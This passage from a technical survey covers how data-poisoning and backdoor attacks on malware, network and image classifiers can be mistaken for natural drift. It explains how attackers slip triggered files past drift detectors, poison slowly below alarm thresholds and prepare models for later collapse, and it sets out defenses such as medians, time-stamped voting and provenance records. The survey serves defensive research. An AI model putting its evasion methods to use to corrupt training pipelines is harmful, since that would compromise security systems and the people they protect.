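The first experiment used network traffic, which the researchers converted into small gray images, one pixel per byte. The benign traffic came from applications such as Gmail and Skype, and the malicious traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) such as Tinba and Shifu. They poisoned the models with the attack of Severi and colleagues, polluting 5% of the benign examples. To simulate drift, they left one application or botnet out of the training data and treated its traffic as new. They trained a model for each combination of three trigger strategies and four left-out sources,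 then kept the eight on which the attack worked more than 75% of the time.

When the researchers left out Gmail and replaced 100 values, the scores of poisoned inputs changed by about 225% on average, compared with about 150% for Gmail traffic and 25 to 75% for the other clean traffic. When they left out Tinba instead, the poisoned inputs still stood out, but Tinba's traffic looked no different from the familiar kinds. They suspect Tinba's traffic blended in because it is spread among that of other sources, whereas Gmail's mostly forms its own cluster.

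The Tinba result is a problem only for detecting drift, since drift that resembles clean traffic won't cause false alarms in an attack detector. The Gmail result is more worrying because the best threshold for flagging poisoned inputs was a change of about 140 to 160%, and the average Gmail input fell in that range. A detector with that threshold would probably reject a large share of the new Gmail traffic.

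Measuring the change as a percentage may add to this problem. A score that moves from −4 to 5 changes by 225%, while one that moves from −0.4 to 0.2 changes by 150%, although the second movement is 15 times smaller. Models are often unsure about unfamiliar inputs, so a drifted input may start with a score near zero and show a large percentage change without any trigger.

DUBIOUS, an older detector that two of the same researchers had built on a similar idea, did much worse. It caught 96% of the poisoned inputs when the rest of the traffic was familiar, but its overall error rate was 32%, mostly because it also flagged benign traffic. When the researchers applied it to the left-out Gmail data, the error rate rose to 72%, compared with 50% for random guessing, and it was wrong about equally often on clean and poisoned inputs.

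Yudin and colleagues repeated their test on about 152,000 Android apps. This time the drifted inputs were malware from families with few known members, and the models classified them little better than chance. Poisoned apps again showed the largest change as the noise increased, followed by drifted apps.

This test examines inputs that arrive after the model has learned the trigger, but the company decides a month earlier. At that point its classifier has never seen the new version number, and the 500 files that contain it are harmless. Replacing the number with another value would change little, whether or not someone planted it. After retraining, the noise test might expose malware that passes as harmless only because of the version number. It could just as easily flag malware whose authors had switched to the new compiler. The company would want to block those files too, but the alarm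 would not show that anyone had planted the number.

### When a drift detector chooses the training data

Security companies can't inspect every file they receive. They can instead rank new files by how unfamiliar they look, have analysts check the top of the list, and add those files to the training set. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked systems that work this way. They used two detectors, CADE and Transcendent, which score individual files rather than compare whole months of data.

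CADE trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the features from that list. The training has two goals. Files of the same class should get similar lists and files of different classes dissimilar ones, and each list should hold enough information to rebuild its file. CADE then finds the center of each class by averaging the lists of its training files. If d is a new file's distance from a center, m the median distance for that class's training files, and b a fixed constant, the file's anomaly score for the class is

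a = |d − m| / (b · m)

A file's overall drift score is its smallest a across all the classes, so a file counts as drifted only if it fits none of them.

Transcendent measures how typical a file is of each class. It calculates a p-value, the share of the class's training files that are at least as unlike the rest of the class as the new file is. In the version that Yang and colleagues used, a file is more typical of a class the farther it lies on that class's side of a decision boundary. The final score is

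p(predicted class) × (1 − the largest p for any other class)

Suppose Transcendent predicts that a file is harmless. If 40% of the harmless training files fit the harmless class no better than this file does, and 5% of the malicious ones fit the malicious class no better than it does, the score is 0.4 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.38. If the 40% were 1% instead, the score would drop to about 0.01, and the file would go near the top of the list for review.

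Neither score indicates why a file is unfamiliar. When Yudin and colleagues ran CADE on their Android apps, it scattered both poisoned and drifted apps across the whole range of representations, so no distance threshold could separate the two.

Under this arrangement, looking unfamiliar helps a polluted file get into the training set. Suppose an attacker uploads harmless programs that contain a trigger. The detector ranks them as highly drifted, an analyst confirms that they are harmless, and the company trains on them. The analyst's check offers no protection because the labels are correct. When the attacker later deploys malware, however, the classifier must classify it as harmless, and it must look familiar enough that no analyst examines it.

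Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the malware met both conditions. In most tests the analysts could check 500 files, so malware escaped review if it ranked below the 500th most drifted file from a real month of later data. Genuine drift can therefore help an attacker escape review, because in a month with many unfamiliar files, malware can look stranger and still miss the top 500.

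The experiments used one collection of Windows programs and one of Android apps. The attacker knew 10% of the original training files, trained a substitute model on them, and used that model to compute a single trigger for all files. For the Windows programs, the attacker could alter only 17 of 2,381 features, and could only increase their values.

When the classifier was used alone, adding 100 polluted Windows programs to its training set led it to accept 87 to 100% of the malware with the trigger, depending on the substitute model. Adding more polluted files generally helped the attacker or made no difference.

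With CADE in place, however, adding more polluted files sometimes lowered the attack's overall success rate. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder's second goal, which is to keep enough information to rebuild each file. The polluted files therefore need distinct encodings, but there is limited room near the center of the harmless class. As their number grows, the autoencoder learns to place files with the trigger farther from the center. The attacker's malware also has the trigger, so it moves away too, and CADE ranks it as more drifted.

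In one combination of models on the Windows data, the average distance from the harmless center rose from 1.15 with 100 polluted files to 2.33 with 1,000. But when the company's autoencoder was larger, the distance was 0.63 with 100 files and 0.59 with 1,000. The attack's success could also fall against Transcendent when it used CADE's type of autoencoder. A defender can hardly rely on an attacker adding too many files, especially since the attacker can test different amounts on a substitute model.

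The experiments don't show how often these detectors would select polluted files over genuinely new ones. To isolate the effect of the pollution, Yang and colleagues assumed that every file added during retraining came from the attacker. In practice, analysts would have to divide their time between the two kinds, and the attacker would control only some of the additions.

They also studied attackers who alter malware after training, without polluting the training data. Larger alterations fooled the classifier more often, but beyond a certain size they made the malware look unlike any known file, and CADE began to flag it. Transcendent was less likely to flag large alterations, because a file can be far from the center of the harmless class and still lie well on the harmless side of the boundary.

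Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, tried to avoid such signals directly. They altered malware to fool a classifier and added a penalty for moving too far from the original. With very small alterations, the best penalty cut the KS distance between the classifier's scores for original and altered malware from 0.018 to 0.012, but only about 3% of the malware evaded the classifier with or without it. Larger alterations without a penalty raised the success rate to 72% and the population stability index to 0.51, twice the usual threshold for a substantial change. With even larger alterations and a penalty based on MMD, 95% evaded the classifier and the index was 0.33. The right penalty may make an attack harder to detect, but the drift was still large enough to notice in these experiments, which included no natural drift that could hide it.

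### A natural shift in photographs

The clearest separation of attacks from drift has been in images. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of new images with a reference set of clean ones, using the internal representations of the classifier it is meant to protect. It combines two measures.

One is the spread of the representations. With the Gaussian similarity k from the MMD test, the spread of a batch is

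V = 1 − average k(φ(x), φ(x′))

where the average is over pairs of different images. The test statistic is the squared difference between the spread of the new batch and that of the reference set. An attack can change the spread even if it leaves the average representation almost where it was, and ordinary MMD tests are much less sensitive to that.

The second measure is stability under noise. The method adds random noise to each image 200 times and records how the representation varies. Attack images tend to lie close to the boundary between classes, so their representations should respond differently from those of ordinary images. An MMD test then compares the patterns of variation in the two sets.

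Zhou and colleagues tested how the measures respond to harmless change using CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photos in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The attack images were CIFAR-10 photos altered to evade the trained classifier. In batches of 50, both measures detected every attack, but the spread measure also flagged 9.75% of the harmless batches and the noise measure 7.77%. When the researchers raised the thresholds until each measure flagged only 1% of the harmless batches, the spread measure still caught 99.93% of the attacks and the noise measure 99.57%.

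This is much easier than finding polluted training data. The attack images exploit weaknesses in one particular trained network, and the test looks for the effects inside that same network. A company deciding whether to train on new files has a network that those files have not yet influenced. The natural shift was also very mild. Both tests have a false-alarm rate of about 5% when nothing has changed, so rates of 8 to 10% mean that the new photos barely affected the results. The researchers also set the stricter thresholds using examples of the shift they wanted to ignore. The company can't get such examples for a compiler update that hasn't been released.

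The attack batches also contained only attack images. When 20% of the images in a batch of 50 were attacks, the spread measure detected 78% of the batches, the noise measure 7%, and the combined test 35%. If only 1% of the data were polluted, there would be about one polluted example in every two batches of that size.

Attackers who know about the test can also weaken it. With batches of ten, an attack designed to evade the spread measure reduced that measure's detection rate from 100% to 19%. The combined test still detected 82% of the attacks designed to evade it.

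Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test checks whether two distributions are equal, not whether a difference is hostile. A natural shift could also cause an alarm if it changed the spread or stability of the representations, as a new camera that produced noisier pictures might. They suggest that similar tests could help clean training data when an attacker contaminates whole batches, but their experiments concern attacks on trained models.

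### What the experiments counted as drift

The four studies used the word "drift" for rather different things, which makes their results hard to combine.

| Study | What counted as drift | What counted as an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Korycki and Krawczyk | Changes over time in artificial and real data streams | Flipped labels, or groups of artificial examples |
| Yudin and colleagues | Applications or malware families left out of training | Malicious inputs with a trigger that the model had learned |
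| Yang and colleagues | Unfamiliar files from a later month | Harmless files with a trigger, then malware with the same trigger |
| Zhou and colleagues | A newer collection of photos in the same classes | Photos altered to fool a trained classifier |

Leaving a family out of the training data is a convenient way to simulate drift, because the researchers know exactly which inputs are new. But it tests only the sudden arrival of something unfamiliar. Real families also change gradually, as Airpush did when Android restricted background activity. The later files that Yang and colleagues used and the real streams in Korycki and Krawczyk's tests are more realistic, but with real data, nobody knows exactly what changed. Korycki and Krawczyk list the type of drift in their six real streams as either mixed or unknown.

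Only Yang and colleagues studied how correctly labeled polluted files get past a drift detector and into the training set, and neither of the detectors they attacked has a way to tell such files from ordinary drift. Yudin and colleagues also used correctly labeled pollution, but only to prepare the models. They applied their method only to inputs that came later.

A more demanding experiment would introduce the same change through both drift and an attack. Researchers could build some programs with a new compiler, edit others to imitate its output, and test whether a detector could tell them apart. The detector would have to find traces left by the editing, because it could not rely on a difference in size between the attack and the drift, or on a trigger the model had already learned. If the imitation were perfect, as in the example of the 500 files, there would be no traces to find.

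### Unusual participants in federated learning

The problem is harder when the defender can't see the data. In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model on their own data and send a server only their updates to the model, so the defender has to judge each client by those updates. An attacker's updates may look unusual, but so may those of an honest hospital whose scanner differs from everyone else's.

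*Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) puts attacks and drift in one category. It describes a method that looks for anomalies in the model weights clients send, and calls a significant departure "client drift". Its definition of poisoning includes deliberate attacks and unintentional damage from labeling errors or changes in a client's data. Grouping them is reasonable if the only aim is to protect the current model. But if the other hospitals will soon buy the new scanner too, the server is discarding data it will need.

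Other defenses treat unusual behavior as a sign of attack. *GShield* (2025) learns what normal updates look like and isolates those that deviate. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) tracks each client's loss from round to round and treats a sudden jump as a sign of poisoning. A new scanner could cause the same jump, because the shared model has not been trained on its images. A clean-label trigger might cause no jump, since the model can usually fit the polluted examples easily.

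*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often classify benign clients as malicious, especially when some attackers try to cause particular errors while others try to damage the model generally.

*FedDAA* (2025) makes a finer distinction among kinds of drift, separating real drift from virtual drift and from changes in how common each label is. It argues that earlier methods often mistook the last two for real drift and threw away old data that were still useful. Because the method distinguishes how a client's data have changed but not why, it would presumably classify feature pollution as virtual drift and go on learning from the polluted client.

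## What if the attacker moves as slowly as natural change?

An attacker who changes the data no faster than ordinary drift can stay below a drift detector's threshold indefinitely while the small changes add up. How far they get depends mainly on how quickly the model forgets old data and how much of the new data they control. Reliable time stamps can guarantee protection against short attacks, but not against long ones.

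### The allowance

Suppose a detector compares each period's data with the previous period's and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds d. An attacker who moves the data by slightly less than d each time, always in the same direction, has moved them by almost kd after k periods. With the KS distance, the attacker cannot move the data by more than kd without an alarm, because the distance between the first period and the last cannot exceed the sum of the steps.

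In practice the attacker has to stay well below d, because chance variation adds to the measured distance. For example, the security company's KS test on a single attribute uses 50,000 harmless files a month and a threshold of 0.0086. If the attacker pollutes 100 files in the first month, 200 in the second and so on, giving all of them the same new highest value, each month differs from the one before by 0.002. That raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 7%. In the twelfth month the attacker pollutes 1,200 of the harmless files, or 1.2% of the training set if half of it is harmless. The attacks of Severi and colleagues worked with 1% of the training set polluted.

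Counting the files with the new value would expose this attacker immediately, but a test based on counts also has to allow some change. If 20,000 harmless files already have a value and the company tests all 2,351 attributes, that value has to gain about 660 files in a month to raise an alarm.

The company could instead compare every month with one fixed month from before the attack. The distance would then reach 0.010 in the fifth month and set off the alarm, and no attacker could gain much more than d in total. But a new compiler that spread at the same rate would also set off the alarm in the fifth month and every month after that. Eventually the company has to accept recent data as its new reference, and any polluted files in that data then count as normal. Comparing each month with both the previous month and the same month a year earlier would limit the attacker's gain per year, but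 only to the amount of change the company tolerates in an ordinary year.

### Boiling the frog

The best-known experiments on slow poisoning are in *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009). They called the method "Boiling Frog", after the folktale that a frog will not notice if its water heats up slowly. They attacked a detector that monitored an internet provider's network for floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Normal traffic on Abilene, an American research network, varied mostly along four such directions, and the detector flagged traffic that strayed too far from them.

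Before launching a flood, the attacker sends extra traffic along the same route, adding more when the route is already busy. This makes traffic on that route vary more, so PCA's directions tilt toward the route and the later flood looks like ordinary variation. This is not quite feature pollution, because the detector has no labels and treats all its training data as normal, but here too the attacker changes only the inputs.

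Without poisoning, the detector missed about 4% of floods. When the attacker raised average traffic on the route by 10% during a single training week, the detector missed 28%. With an increase of about 18%, it missed half.

In the slow version, the attacker increased traffic by a fixed percentage each week, and the detector was retrained weekly on the previous week's traffic, minus anything it had flagged. With 5% growth, the detector missed half the floods after three weeks, and with 15% growth it missed more than 70%. If the growth compounds, three weeks at 5% add about 16%, not much less than the one-week attack. The attacker's main advantage is that no single week stands out. At growth rates of 1, 2 and 5%, the detector rejected only about 5% of the extra traffic each week. At 15% it rejected much more at first, but after a month of retraining on polluted traffic, its rejection rate fell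 to the same level.

The researchers tested these slow attacks on simulated traffic that did not drift from week to week. They had six months of real Abilene data, but it changed so much that the PCA detector did not work consistently from one week to the next. They acknowledge that a detector learning from changing data can't distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. So the experiments show that a slow attack can corrupt a detector, but not how hard the attack is to detect among natural changes. Real drift might help conceal the attack, or it might disrupt the attacker's schedule.

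*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) had already found that keeping more of PCA's directions did not help. The defense in *ANTIDOTE* changes how the detector measures variation. Ordinary PCA finds the directions with the largest variance, which a few extreme readings can greatly inflate. The new detector instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the readings from their median. For the readings 1 to 9, the median absolute deviation is 2 and the standard deviation is 2.7. If an attacker changes the 9 to 1,000, the median absolute deviation is still 2, but the standard deviation rises to 332. The detector also sets its alarm threshold using medians.

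Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on this detector and that it did about as well as ordinary PCA on clean data. Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010) found that 10% extra traffic in a one-week attack greatly weakened the PCA detector but only slightly affected the new one. Other kinds of detector may resist slow attacks without such changes. Kravchik and Shabtai's *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) studied autoencoder-based detectors that keep learning while they monitor industrial control systems, and described them as robust to poisoning.

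Medians protect a model by limiting the influence of any unusual minority in the data. A genuine change, such as the switch to a new compiler, often starts as a minority too, so medians also limit its influence at first.

### How far an attacker can push a detector

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out exactly how far slow poisoning can shift a very simple detector. The detector keeps the average, c, of n training points and flags any new point more than a distance r from c. Each accepted point then enters the average. The attacker knows c at every step and wants the detector to accept some malicious point outside this radius.

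The attacker's best move is always to submit a point at the very edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious one. The detector accepts it, c moves slightly, and the edge moves with it. Let D be the distance that c has moved in that direction, measured in radii. If the detector never forgets a point, each new one counts for less than the one before, and after i attack points

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

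If the detector keeps n fixed by dropping an old point for every new one, as it must to follow drift, each attack point has the same effect as the last:

D = i/n

The table gives the number of attack points needed when n is 1,000.

| Distance to move c | Detector keeps everything | Detector keeps n fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

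The attack is therefore easy because the detector forgets old points. Kloft and Laskov also tried having the detector drop the old point most similar to the new one, which should keep more variety in the data, but the attacker's progress was still linear.

These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Suppose instead that they supply only a share ν, and that the honest points still average out at the original center. At each step, the attack pushes c forward by ν/n radii on average, and the honest points pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance when

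D = ν / (1 − ν)

On average, c never moves farther than this, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move it by at most 0.053 radii, and one who controls 20% by at most 0.25. If the malicious point lies farther outside the edge than that, prolonging the attack does not help.

As c moves, however, some honest points may fall outside the radius. The detector then rejects them, and they no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to stop the updates and restore a safe version whenever the share of honest points rejected exceeds a limit α. The bound becomes

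D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053. The company can use this rule only if it can tell which rejected points are honest.

They tested the theory on real requests to a web server and 20 types of known exploit. An attacker who supplied all the new data never had to replace more than 35% of the training points. The formula predicted that an attacker with limited control would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. In a simulation of one exploit with a predicted share of 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

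This is a much stronger result than a drift alarm can provide, but it depends on the honest data staying where they are. If they drift, c follows them, and the limit applies to c's distance from the honest average rather than from its starting point. The defender can't measure that distance without knowing which points are honest. The result also applies only to averages. An attacker with 1% of the data could move c by only about 0.01 radii, but 1% was enough to plant a trigger in a malware classifier, because a classifier can learn a separate rule for a rare pattern.

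### Preparing a model for a later batch

Gradual poisoning can cause sudden damage. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies models that update on each batch of data as it arrives. The attacker uses a series of batches to make the model vulnerable to one particular later batch, which then ruins its accuracy in a single step. Accuracy stays nearly normal until then, so monitoring it gives no warning.

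The attack uses a simple approximation. Let g be the gradient of the model's loss on ordinary test data, h the gradient on the next training batch, and β the size of the training step. After the update,

new test loss ≈ old test loss − β(g · h)

In normal training, g and h point in roughly similar directions, so g · h is positive and the loss falls. The attacker wants g · h to be strongly negative for the final batch. Both gradients depend on the model's weights, which the attacker can change through the earlier batches. The attacker therefore makes small changes to the images in each early batch so that training on them keeps the model accurate but makes g · h for the final batch a little more negative. The labels stay the same, so this is feature pollution.

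In the main experiment, Pang and colleagues first trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images for 20,000 steps. One ordinary poisoned batch cut its accuracy from 83% to 72%. In the new attack, they altered every image for 1,000 steps, during which accuracy stayed at about 82%. A single batch of clean images then cut it to 28%. An investigator who examined the batch that caused the collapse would find nothing wrong with it.

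The polluted images were only about 5% of all the data the network had seen, but 100% of what it saw during the preparation. The attacker also has to know the model's weights at every step and have the final batch in advance. That is more plausible in federated learning, where the server sends the weights to every client, than at a security company. A company that tests each update before releasing it would notice the collapse, but it would have to return to a version from before the preparation, because the version just before the collapse is already vulnerable.

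*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) points out that spreading the effect over many model states also lets the attacker avoid changing any one example noticeably.

### Models that learn one task after another

Continual learning, in which a model learns new tasks without starting again from scratch, seems to suit a slow attacker, but there is little research on this. Zhao and colleagues list the gradual poisoning of such models over many learning cycles as a direction for future work. They also suggest that continual updating makes models more resistant to traditional poisoning. But in experiments by Pawlak and colleagues, corrupting a single task did lasting damage. They add that most standard defenses rely on only a small fraction of the training data being bad. An attacker who controls one task may pollute all of its data, leaving no clean majority to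 compare with. The few defenses designed for continual learning deal only with backdoors.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes the attacker by K, the number of tasks they can poison, and M, a limit on the average squared size of the changes to each of those tasks. An attack is infrequent if K stays bounded however many tasks the model learns. Within the limit M, the attacker can shift the data in a consistent direction or make them more scattered. M is much like the allowance d, except that the changes may affect labels as well as inputs.

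Recent work on malware has not tested long campaigns either. In Yang and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the company retrained its models only once before the attacker used the trigger, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker adds a few files at every update for a year.

### A guarantee based on time

The defenses so far limit how much data an attacker can change, or how fast. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit the time available instead. They argue that an attacker can often post more examples or open more accounts at little cost, but can't go back and start earlier. They give each example a time stamp and describe an attack by two numbers:

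- earliness: how long before the end of data collection the first polluted example appeared
- duration: the time from the first polluted example to the last

The attacker may pollute any number of examples. They may also remove clean examples, or block one and resubmit it later. The only restriction is that every polluted example must have a time stamp from within the period of the attack.

Their defense, temporal aggregation, trains a new classifier each period on the data from the last n periods. To classify an input, the latest k classifiers vote. An attack that began τ periods ago can have affected only the newest τ classifiers, and the rest are the same as they would have been without it. The result for an input therefore cannot change if, among the k − τ older classifiers,

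votes for the winner ≥ votes for any other answer + τ

(A tie may require one more vote.) For example, suppose the company uses 24 classifiers, one trained on each of the last 24 months of data, and an attack began five months ago. Of the 19 older classifiers, 14 label a file malicious and five label it harmless. Even if the attacker controls all five newer votes, the result is 14 to 10, and the company still blocks the file.

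A similar guarantee covers attacks that ended some time ago. An attack lasting τ can affect at most τ + n − 1 classifiers in a row, and the winner's lead has to be large enough wherever that run falls in the sequence.

Wang and Feizi tested this on about 192,000 headlines that HuffPost, an American news site, published over 71 months. The task was to predict which of 41 sections each headline came from. They assumed the data were clean and calculated what an attack would have needed in order to change each prediction. With 24 monthly classifiers, a sizable share of the predictions were provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

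The guarantee cannot cover attacks that affect more than half the votes. With 24 monthly classifiers, any attacker who has been active for 13 months controls a majority, including the one in the allowance example who adds 100 files a month. The company could use more classifiers, but the extra ones would be trained on older data, which is less like current data. On world news, a classifier trained on the latest month was 59% accurate, and one trained on the latest twelve months was 26% accurate. Travel headlines changed less, and training on the extra months raised accuracy from 52% to 62%.

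Voting delays the response to genuine changes for the same reason that it delays an attack. If the older classifiers flag programs built with the new compiler, they may outvote the newer ones for a year, and the company would block legitimate software during that time.

The guarantee fails if the attacker can forge time stamps. They could upload files in one afternoon with dates from 13 different months and, if the company trains its classifiers from that archive, influence 13 of the 24. Longer training windows make this easier. When each classifier uses three months of data, every polluted month affects three classifiers, so polluting five well-chosen months is enough to influence 13.

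The source of the time stamp therefore matters. The creation date inside a Windows program is useless here because whoever makes the file can set it to anything. A publication date is only as reliable as the website that provides it. Wang and Feizi mention using the date when the collector first saw each example, which an outsider can't change without breaking into the company's records. Classifiers that the company trained and stored in earlier months are also safe from later files, whatever dates those files carry. For data that someone else collected, the company would need signed records to show that the dates are genuine.

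## What can records of origin settle?

Records of origin can show who supplied a group of files, when, and whether anyone has changed the files since. This often helps distinguish pollution from drift, because natural drift tends to appear in data from many unrelated sources, while an attacker usually controls only a few. But drift sometimes appears in only a few sources, an attacker sometimes controls many, and records of who supplied a file don't show why they supplied it.

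### Counting the sources

Suppose the security company's upload log shows that all 500 files with the new version number came from three accounts. Bayes' rule gives the effect of this evidence:

odds of an attack after seeing the log = odds before × P(log | attack) / P(log | compiler update)

Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all attackers would use three accounts or fewer, and that one compiler update in 100 would first appear in files from so few accounts. A log showing three accounts or fewer then multiplies the odds of an attack by 50. If the company had put the odds at 1 to 1,000, they are now 1 to 20, which is a good reason to investigate but not to accuse anyone. The contents of the files cannot change the odds, because an attack and a compiler update would produce the same files.

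Innocent changes sometimes come from very few sources. A software company might switch to a new compiler before anyone else and upload its whole catalog from one account. A factory might be the first to replace its sensors with a new model, or a change in the law might affect customers in only one region. In each case the new data would be as concentrated as an attacker's.

An attacker can also spread files over many accounts. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that where a system learns from its users' data, an attacker can inject malicious examples just by creating an account. If accounts are free, files that come from 300 accounts are hardly more likely to be innocent than files that come from three. The company should therefore count sources that an attacker would find hard to multiply, such as paying customers, physical sensors or accounts with years of ordinary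 activity.

### Testing the data one source at a time

Researchers at IBM built a filter on this idea in 2017. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, assume that the attacker can compromise some sources but not all, and cannot forge the record of which source supplied each example. They also assume that the defender has some trusted examples, which someone has checked by hand or which come from a tightly controlled source. The filter works as follows:

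1. Choose a type of record, such as the device, user account, location or firmware version, and group the untrusted data by it.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except one group.
3. Compare the accuracy of the two models on the trusted examples.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, discard the group permanently.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next group.

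An older method, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests examples individually. One example rarely changes a model much, so its effect is harder to measure than that of a whole group. Testing groups is also much faster, because the number of models to train depends on the number of sources rather than examples.

In one experiment, poisoning 200 of 1,000 training examples lowered accuracy by about 20% on average. The filter needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defense, and with 280 it did nearly as well as removing all the poison. The table gives average accuracy in another experiment, where each device supplied 50 examples. There were two classes, so 50% is no better than guessing.

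| Devices compromised | No defense | RONI, improved version | Filter by source | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 89% | 83% | 93% |
| 20% | 62% | 66% | 73% | 93% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 74% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 92% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 56% | 91% |

With 10% of devices compromised, the filter did worse than no defense. This is probably because it discards any group whose removal raises accuracy at all, and removing an honest group will sometimes do that by chance.

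The same team (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues) addressed this problem in a later paper, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*. They first measured how much accuracy changed when they removed groups of trusted data, then discarded an untrusted group only if removing it raised accuracy by more than the average of those changes plus one standard deviation. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest groups would still exceed this threshold, so a company with hundreds of suppliers would need a stricter one. With 300 trusted examples, the new version improved accuracy even when 70% of the devices were compromised.

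### When no data are trusted

Baracaldo and colleagues also designed a version for defenders who have no trusted examples. It splits each source's data at random into a training part and an evaluation part. When it tests a source, it removes that source's data from both parts, because a dishonest source could otherwise influence its own evaluation.

They show this with a simulation that has one feature, x, and a true boundary between the classes at x = 0. A dishonest source adds examples at x = 10 and x = 1 with the wrong label, which moves the learned boundary to 2.84. Training without that source moves it back to −0.20. But if the source's examples at x = 1 stay in the evaluation data, the corrected model's correct predictions for them are counted as errors. Its measured accuracy falls from 82% to 78%, so the dishonest source appears to help. When the source's examples are removed from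 the evaluation data too, accuracy rises from 82% to 93%, and the filter discards the source.

Two dishonest sources can still help each other pass the filter. In another simulation, device A adds mislabeled examples at x = 5 and device B adds them at x = 2.5, which moves the boundary to 4.54. When the filter tests A, B's examples are still in the evaluation data. Removing A's data lowers measured accuracy from 89% to 78%, so A passes. Baracaldo and colleagues found that the filter would still catch B. They suggest testing the other devices again whenever the filter discards one, which raises the number of tests for k devices from about k to about k².

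This version improved accuracy when less than 25% of the data was poisoned, but was no better than having no defense once the share reached 25%.

The attacker in these studies could change labels as well as inputs, and one of the two attacks in the main experiments flipped labels. But the later paper also describes a case of feature pollution. A regulator trains a model of how factory emissions affect a city's air, using chemical readings from sensors around each factory. The managers of one factory want a harmful chemical to look harmless, so they release it beside their own sensors when they expect the city's air to be very good. The readings are accurate, and so are the air-quality figures that serve as labels. All the misleading readings come from one factory, so a record of origin lets the regulator test them as a group.

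### Pollution that leaves accuracy unchanged

The filter can miss feature pollution because it discards a source only if that source lowers accuracy. Many clean-label attacks, such as the one-photo attack in *Poison Frogs!*, barely affect accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Suppose the security company tests the three accounts that supplied the 500 files. It trains one model with their files and one without, then compares the models on trusted files, none of which has the new version number. The models will give almost the same answers, so the accounts will pass. The accounts would do even better if the trusted set included some genuine programs from the new compiler, because learning the new number would help the model classify those programs as harmless.

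Baracaldo and colleagues allow the defender to measure something other than overall accuracy. The company could put the new version number on malware it already has and count how many of these files each model classifies as harmless. If the count is much higher for the model trained on the 500 files, that model has learned to treat the number as a sign of harmless software. This test would probably detect the trigger but give the same result after a compiler update, because both histories produce the same model. The company could still remove the weakness without knowing its cause, by adding the altered malware to the training set with the correct label, "malicious". But it must know which attribute to alter, and a real trigger may combine several.

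### What hashes, signatures and logs prove

All these methods need records that an attacker can't forge, and several cryptographic tools can help provide them.

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If a company records each file's hash on arrival, it can later check that the file is still the same. Comparing hashes can also reveal that someone replaced a web page after a dataset listed it but before the company downloaded it.

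A digital signature links a file to a person or device. The signer computes it from the file's hash and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Some sensors can sign their readings with a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose tiny manufacturing differences act as a key that no other sensor can copy.

An append-only log is a list of events in which each entry's hash also covers the previous one:

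hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function. If someone changes an old entry, its hash changes and so do all the later ones. Anyone who kept a copy of a recent hash will notice the difference. A log like this can also protect the arrival dates that time-stamp defenses rely on.

Content credentials are signed information attached to a photo, video or other file, stating where it came from and how people have edited it.

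| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file has not changed since someone recorded the hash | That the file was clean at that time |
| Signature | Someone with the key signed exactly this file | That the signer is honest, or that nobody stole the key |
| Append-only log | Nobody has rewritten the old entries | That the entries were true when someone made them |
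| Content credentials | What the signer stated about the file's origin and edits | That the statement or the content is true |

An attacker who uploads polluted files from their own account can pass all these checks. The company will hash the files correctly and log the right account and time.

Developers' signatures could settle the case of the 500 files, though. Suppose developers the company trusts signed all the original programs. An attacker who changes the version number in a signed program invalidates its signature and can't create a new one without the developer's key. If the developers had rebuilt the programs with the new compiler, they would have signed them again, so the two histories would produce different files. This doesn't work for unsigned programs, and an attacker could also write new harmless programs and sign them with their own key.

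### Advice from security agencies

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommended many of these tools in *AI Data Security*. They advise companies to keep a signed, append-only database of where their data came from and to have each person who revises the data sign the change. Before each training run, the company should check the database's certificate and stop if the check fails.

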